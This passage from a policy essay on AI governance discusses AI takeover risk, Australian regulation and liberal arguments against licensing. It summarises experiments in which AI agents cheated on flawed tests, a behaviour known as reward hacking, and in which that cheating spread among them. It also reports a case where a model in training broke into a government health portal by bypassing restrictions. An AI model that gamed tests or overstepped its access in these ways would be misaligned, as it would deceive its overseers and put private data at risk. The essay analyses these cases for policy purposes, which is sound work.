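Goldstein and Salib argue that when an AI is aligned with a particular person, a court can punish that person and the AI will behave better, because it serves that person's interests. This covers a good deal of ordinary misuse, but it assumes that somebody has solved the alignment problem. Legal rights could give AI with its own goals something to lose, since a system that can own property can also pay a fine. But courts would then have to work out which of many identical copies broke the law, and the rights would also give AI systems more power.

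The second difficulty is that an AI system might gain power without anyone's cooperation. Even a dictator needs soldiers and clerks who obey, but an AI system that could plan and persuade better than people, and run in thousands of copies, might not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top a "singleton". Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* argues that many people in the AI industry believe they are building an instrument of this kind. If they are right, a government that leaves the industry alone may allow the top-down remaking of society that classical liberals oppose.

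The essay draws on the writing of Dean Ball, a classical liberal and former adviser to the Trump administration. Ball replied that a singleton is unlikely, and compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which nobody could have predicted and which ended well. Goldstein and Salib add that a permanent takeover would require an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, and that no such institution has ever existed. The historical record is reassuring about human organisations, but it is weaker evidence about AI because dependence on people has helped keep those organisations in check.

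Even a greedy company needs living customers, but a machine with its own aims might not. Goldstein and Salib discuss a milder version of this worry, from a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, that governments will have little reason to represent citizens once taxes come mainly from AI profits. Goldstein and Salib reply that the AI's owners could refuse to pay taxes or threaten to stop production, much as workers strike today. That reply works as long as the owners can still switch the machines off.

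Institutions may also adapt too slowly. People usually repair them after something has gone wrong, and the welfare state took decades to build. AI might act faster than legislators can revise the rules, and a bad enough failure would leave nobody to revise them. All these objections concern very capable systems with aims of their own. They have little force against a spending limit on today's AI office assistant, so the two sides disagree mostly about which systems to prepare for and how soon.

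Safety researchers also resent the suggestion that they have overlooked institutions. Those who work on technical alignment often write about governance and about companies that cut corners to stay ahead of rivals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, gave up technical alignment research to work on governance. Many of these researchers think safety needs both technical work and governance, just as a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses needs both sealed rooms and rules that make the staff use them. The rooms are still worth improving even if some laboratories are careless.

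This complaint applies only to people who offer institutions as a replacement for technical work. Chai avoids it by treating the two as complements. Goldstein and Salib are more open to it, because they write that the danger of one set of values ruling forever is "not primarily a technical question".

### Cheating among AI agents

One hope on the institutional side is that many AI systems will keep one another in check, as people do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments relevant to this hope, with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. Vaid fixed the designs and predictions in advance. Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and later experiments repeated the main conditions with other models.

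Each agent received a programming problem with a test that contained a wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to tailor their code to the test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent could therefore pass the test only by cheating, and an honest agent would either fail it or report it. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

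Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier code, with labels showing whether the system had accepted it. The table gives results from several of the experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agents could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat marked as accepted | 94% |
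| A cheat marked as accepted, then a note that an audit had reversed this and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, plus the same warning | 20% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. Vaid suggests that cheating spreads because the "accepted" label works as permission and because the record shows later agents code that passes the test. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but agents can still see the code.

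These results are limited evidence about punishment, because the agents who copied the cheat faced no penalty themselves. They had only read in an audit note that a teammate had been penalized, and an agent that stood to lose something might behave differently. The rejected cheat also stayed in the record, where other agents could copy it, whereas a company that catches a fraud doesn't usually send its staff the instructions. Vaid recommends testing whether cheating stops when the system removes the rejected cheat. The tasks were all programming problems, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

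The experiments support Berg's general point that the rules around a model matter. A single sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Early warnings also reduced cheating. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

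Training matters too. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, worked under the same rules and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Models may not always rank this way, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The results are a problem for the 2023 proposal. A smart contract that paid for any program passing the visible tests would have paid the agents that cheated and rejected every correct program. These agents exploited a gap in the rules, which is half of Williamson's definition of opportunism, although Davidson had argued that machines are not opportunistic. An employer would have to guard against such behaviour whatever goes on inside the model.

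A manager can also guard against cheating by replacing an AI agent that has seen a cheat accepted with one that hasn't, but can't make human employees forget what a colleague got away with. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%.

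Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds when honest agents stayed silent, and reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Google DeepMind saw something similar when it set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that one agent found a flaw in the grading program and that the trick spread in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents reported the cheating, but according to Vaid they had no tools to stop it. DeepMind's agents had monitors among them, like the users in the lasting arrangements Ostrom studied, but lacked the penalties for offenders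 that those arrangements also had.

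## Berg's case against licensing and precautionary AI rules

Berg and his colleagues warn against licensing AI models. Under licensing, nobody may build or release a model without permission, whereas penalties apply only after somebody has broken a rule. Allen, Berg and Lane explained their objections in a December 2023 submission to a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry. They addressed four worries about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images: false answers, bias, lost jobs and weak competition.

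They argue that people who apply the precautionary principle give too much weight to visible harms and too little to future benefits. A newspaper can report that a chatbot libelled someone, for example, but not which companies a rule kept from being founded. Generative AI is a general purpose technology, which many industries can adapt to their own needs. Its benefits are therefore spread across the economy and over many years, and nobody can list them in advance.

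Distant harms are just as easy to overlook, though, because a catastrophe that has never happened gets no more news coverage than an industry that nobody founded. Catastrophe is not among the submission's four topics.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

An illustration with invented numbers shows where the two sides part. Suppose a rule costs 10 and removes a risk completely.

| Possible loss | Chance without the rule | Expected loss | Is the rule worth 10? |
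|---|---|---|---|
| 100, repairable | 5% | 5 | No |
| 10,000, irreparable | 0.5% | 50 | Yes |
| 10,000, irreparable | 0.05% | 5 | No |

The first row is Berg's case. Here lawmakers can also wait for an accident before making a rule, because people can repair the damage and learn what went wrong. In the second row, the rule is worth having even if it removes only a quarter of the risk. Waiting for evidence is no longer cautious there, because the evidence would come only from the loss.

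The third row differs from the second only in the probability. The answer changes when the probability falls below 0.1%. Nobody can measure such a small probability for an event without precedent, so two people can agree on all the arithmetic and still disagree about the rule.

Berg's side can also dispute the cost. If the rule delays new medicines and other benefits worth 45, its full cost is 55, and the second row no longer justifies it. Leaving out that 45 would underweight future benefits. But a calculation that adds overlooked benefits should also add harms that nobody has thought of yet.

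### False answers and biased ones

Most false answers belong in the first row. A hallucination is invented content that a model presents as fact. Allen and colleagues say hallucinations occur because generative AI predicts plausible content, and because the variability that makes it creative also causes errors. They expect users to grow more sceptical and to check answers through their own searches or expertise.

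Errors are less closely linked to variability than they suggest. Developers can make a language model give the same answer each time it gets the same prompt by having it always choose the most likely next word, but that answer can still be false. Scepticism also protects only people who know they are dealing with AI. A client who receives a consultant's report may not know which paragraphs to doubt.

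On bias, the submission applies the comparative method Williamson recommended. Models learn prejudice from human writing, and the people who rate their answers during training may add their own. No unbiased model is available, so the useful question is "biased compared to what?" An employer who rejects a skewed screening tool may go back to relying on a manager whose judgement is worse.

The comparison is sound, but it requires measuring how often the tool and the manager each make mistakes, which takes more information than the submission provides for. Developers have not been forthcoming. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49 out of 100 and Amazon's Titan 41 on a Stanford University openness index in 2024, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*.

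When many employers use the same model, its mistakes can also shut an applicant out of many jobs at once. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a suitable applicant 20% of the time. The chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million if their mistakes are independent, but one in five if they all use one model that makes the same mistake everywhere. The submission also leaves users to decide which biases they will tolerate, but in hiring the user is the employer, and the applicant has no say.

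The three researchers made a similar submission to the Australian Senate's committee on adopting AI. In its 2024 report, the committee quoted their explanation of what causes bias and hallucination, but drew a stricter conclusion from it. The committee reasoned that generative models may be unsuitable for some high-risk settings because they are creative by nature and hard to explain.

The committee recommended a dedicated AI law for high-risk uses throughout the economy. The law would define high risk by general principles and a list of examples, including all general-purpose models, such as large language models. The committee included them partly because Amazon, Google and Meta had avoided many of the senators' questions about training data. That is a good reason to make companies disclose more, but a weaker reason to call every use of a language model high-risk, since the same model may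 screen job applicants and write party invitations.

### Who gains from a licence

Allen and colleagues predict that licensing would lead to lock-in and regulatory capture. Lawmakers would write rules for a technology they don't yet understand, and the rules would stay after the technology had changed. Regulation would also come to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Licences could keep out new competitors and concentrate power in the companies that already have them.

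In a hypothetical case where approval costs $5 million, a developer with a budget of $1 billion spends 0.5% of it on the licence, while a developer with $10 million spends half. Munnelly and Rynne, of the consultancy KPMG, similarly argue that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small businesses that use AI than on large ones.

The submission cites May 2023 testimony to the US Congress by the head of OpenAI, then the best-known AI developer, as an example of a call for licensing. The testimony fits the suspicion of regulatory capture, though a company can benefit from a rule and still be right about it. In Australia, the large companies lobbied the other way. Parliament of Australia records that the arguments for adapting existing laws came particularly from big technology companies, some of which opposed the high-risk label because compliance would be burdensome. If companies can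 influence regulation for their own benefit, they can also use that influence to weaken it.

The senators replied that a company rich enough to build a general-purpose model can afford to comply. This answers the complaint about cost for Google or Amazon, but not for a university group or a start-up that adapts somebody else's model. Exempting small developers would solve much of the problem, but Allen and colleagues don't discuss such an exemption. Their prediction about capture is plausible, but they haven't tested it, and they cite no study of an industry that became more concentrated because of licensing.

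They correctly predicted that large closed models would coexist in the market with many open-source ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the weights of their leading models, while Mistral in France and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, have published the weights of several models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without asking its developer.

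Open models don't always come from small or independent developers, since Meta, one of the world's largest companies, has released them too. The forecast's success also doesn't confirm the accompanying warning that regulation would push the market towards closed models. China has had binding AI rules since 2021, which the Tech Policy Design Centre at the Australian National University called some of the most significant by any major power, yet the open model Kimi still appeared there. Those rules differ from a licence to build models, so the example shows only that open models can survive a good deal of regulation.

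Criminals can also use open models, and the developer can't monitor or cut off somebody who runs a model on their own computer. The submission doesn't mention this drawback.

Where the harm is repairable, better security may cost less than restricting the models. A check before release makes most sense for open models that could do much more serious harm, because a company can withdraw a closed model from its servers but nobody can recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. Such a check would still burden the open developers whom Allen and colleagues want to protect.

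### Australia changes course twice

Australian policy went from proposing AI-specific rules to relying on existing law and back again within about two years. In September 2024 the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, covering testing, transparency and accountability. It offered three ways to enact them: amending the laws for each field, passing a framework law, or passing a single AI Act.

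The Senate committee chose the AI Act because it feared that separate amendments would leave gaps. The government had already identified some gaps in its own paper. Many laws are written on the assumption that a human makes the decision, so it is unclear who is legally responsible for an AI system's decision, and an injured person may be unable to find out how the system worked. In their *Dissenting report*, opposition senators McGrath and Reynolds wanted safeguards that did not infringe on AI's opportunities.

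The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, preferred to rely on existing law. The argument for this resembles Hayek's. A health regulator knows hospitals and a financial regulator knows banks, while a new AI office would have to learn about both. Lorraine Finlay, the Human Rights Commissioner, told the Senate committee that discrimination law already covers new technology and that special rules should fill only the gaps. Stephen King of the Productivity Commission also argues in *On AI, Australia is finally asking the right questions* (2026) that no single policy will suit data centres, model training and the use of AI, because they raise different problems.

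By August 2025 the government had resisted pressure from unions and lobby groups for heavy regulation. Queensland Economy Watch reports that Berg welcomed this because it gave Australia a chance to benefit from AI sooner. The summary of the same conversation in Economics Explored's *AI’s Economic Disruption* goes further and says governments should "cautiously avoid AI regulation", but that is the podcast's wording and may not be Berg's.

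The UTS Human Technology Institute's *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework* (2025) challenged the assumption that fewer rules mean faster adoption. It argued that firms invest less in data, skills and reorganisation when they can't tell what the rules will be. The absence of AI law gives them certainty only if they expect it to last.

The National AI Plan of December 2025 left most harms to existing laws and industry codes. The Australian Government (2026) repeated this position in its March 2026 reply to the Senate committee. The government had set aside A$29.8 million over four years for an AI Safety Institute, which would test advanced models but "will not be a regulator".

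Critics thought this inadequate. Toby Walsh, a leading Australian AI researcher, warned that a lack of guardrails put young people at risk of being "sacrificed for the profits of big tech", as Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026) report in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety*. The government had just scrapped a planned advisory body of AI experts. In July, after a minister said that powerful models were already cheating and deceiving, the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall called for more ambition (*Australia’s government has woken up to the risks of AI*, 2026). The argument for new law is strong here, because an institute that can only test and advise could not make a company fix a dangerous fault it found.

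That month the government did promise legislation, but the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* dealt mainly with data centres' use of power and water and with artists' control over their work. OpenAI then disclosed that in June one of its models, still in training, had broken into a government health statistics portal, bypassing restrictions and reaching a section with private files. OpenAI told the government only in September, in a message to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

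On November 10 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory safeguards and a regulator to enforce them. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that companies with frontier models would have to allow independent evaluation, keep security controls throughout development and use, and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), frontier models are the most technologically advanced ones, and the government had set no date for introducing the bill.

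The plan is narrower than the licensing that Allen and colleagues warned about. It imposes continuing duties, and Xinhua's account mentions no approval before release. Small developers would mostly escape it, which weakens the objection about concentration. The objection about lock-in still applies, because somebody will have to keep redefining "most advanced" as the technology improves.

The break-in also exposes a weakness in the 2023 argument about users. The people whose files were at risk had not chosen to use the model, so experience with chatbots would not have helped them. The software researcher Chetan Arora, quoted in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026), adds that a duty to report doesn't prevent the next breach. Arora wants every AI agent to have written limits on what it may do alone, and a rule that it stops when a system refuses it access. Berg, Davidson and Potts had similar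 limits in mind when they proposed smart contracts for language models, but Arora would have the law require such limits.

### What polycentric governance would need

Berg proposes polycentric governance as an alternative to precautionary control. The publisher's description of Berg's 2026 book lists three standards to guide it: pluralism, contestability and due process.

In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, these standards might work as follows. Several independent laboratories could test the system, and the hospital could choose among them (pluralism). Doctors or rival researchers could challenge a laboratory's results and have the system retested (contestability). A patient who lost a place on a waiting list because of the system could see the reasons and ask a person to reconsider the decision (due process). The medical regulator, the insurer and the courts would each keep their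 own responsibilities.

The description leaves questions open even in this simple case. Somebody must pay the laboratories, and a developer that pays and can choose among them may choose the most lenient. Two bodies may also disagree about whether the system is safe. Most importantly, one of them needs the power to stop the hospital from using it. The description doesn't give any body that power or include a way to settle such a disagreement, so the proposal is hard to compare with an AI Act whose duties lawmakers have written down.

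Ostrom's research makes the omission more serious. The lasting arrangements she studied had monitors, graduated penalties and ways to keep outsiders away from the resource. Villagers can see who is cutting timber, but a rival, insurer or customer can't see what happens during another company's training run. The government didn't learn that OpenAI's model had reached the health portal until about three months afterward. An open model is even harder to govern this way, because its users are strangers to one another and nobody can shut them out.

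A legal duty to report incidents could therefore make polycentric governance work better. Courts, insurers and independent testers can all do more once they know what has gone wrong, and they can use the information without agreeing on a single policy. The Kingston AI Group, a body of Australian AI researchers, suggested to the Senate committee a comparable measure, an audit body that would hold companies to their statements about their products. A classical liberal could accept such a body fairly easily, since it would enforce companies' promises while leaving them free to decide what to promise.

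Some scholars close to Berg's tradition also see dangers in unplanned order. *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI* uses Austrian economics, the school of Hayek and Kirzner, and credits decentralised experimentation with much of generative AI's capacity to adapt and innovate. But it also draws on research into "perverse emergent orders", in which separate choices add up to a harmful pattern. In a bank run, for example, each depositor has good reason to withdraw money before the others do, and together they ruin the bank. AI developers could similarly undermine safety if each shortened its testing because its rivals had. The cheating that spread among Vaid's agents was also an unplanned order.

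The paper distinguishes the tools that guide AI, such as a test or a reporting duty, from the institutions that design and enforce them. Berg's three standards apply to the institutions, so a polycentric system could still adopt a strict pre-release test if its members thought the risk belonged in the second row of the table.
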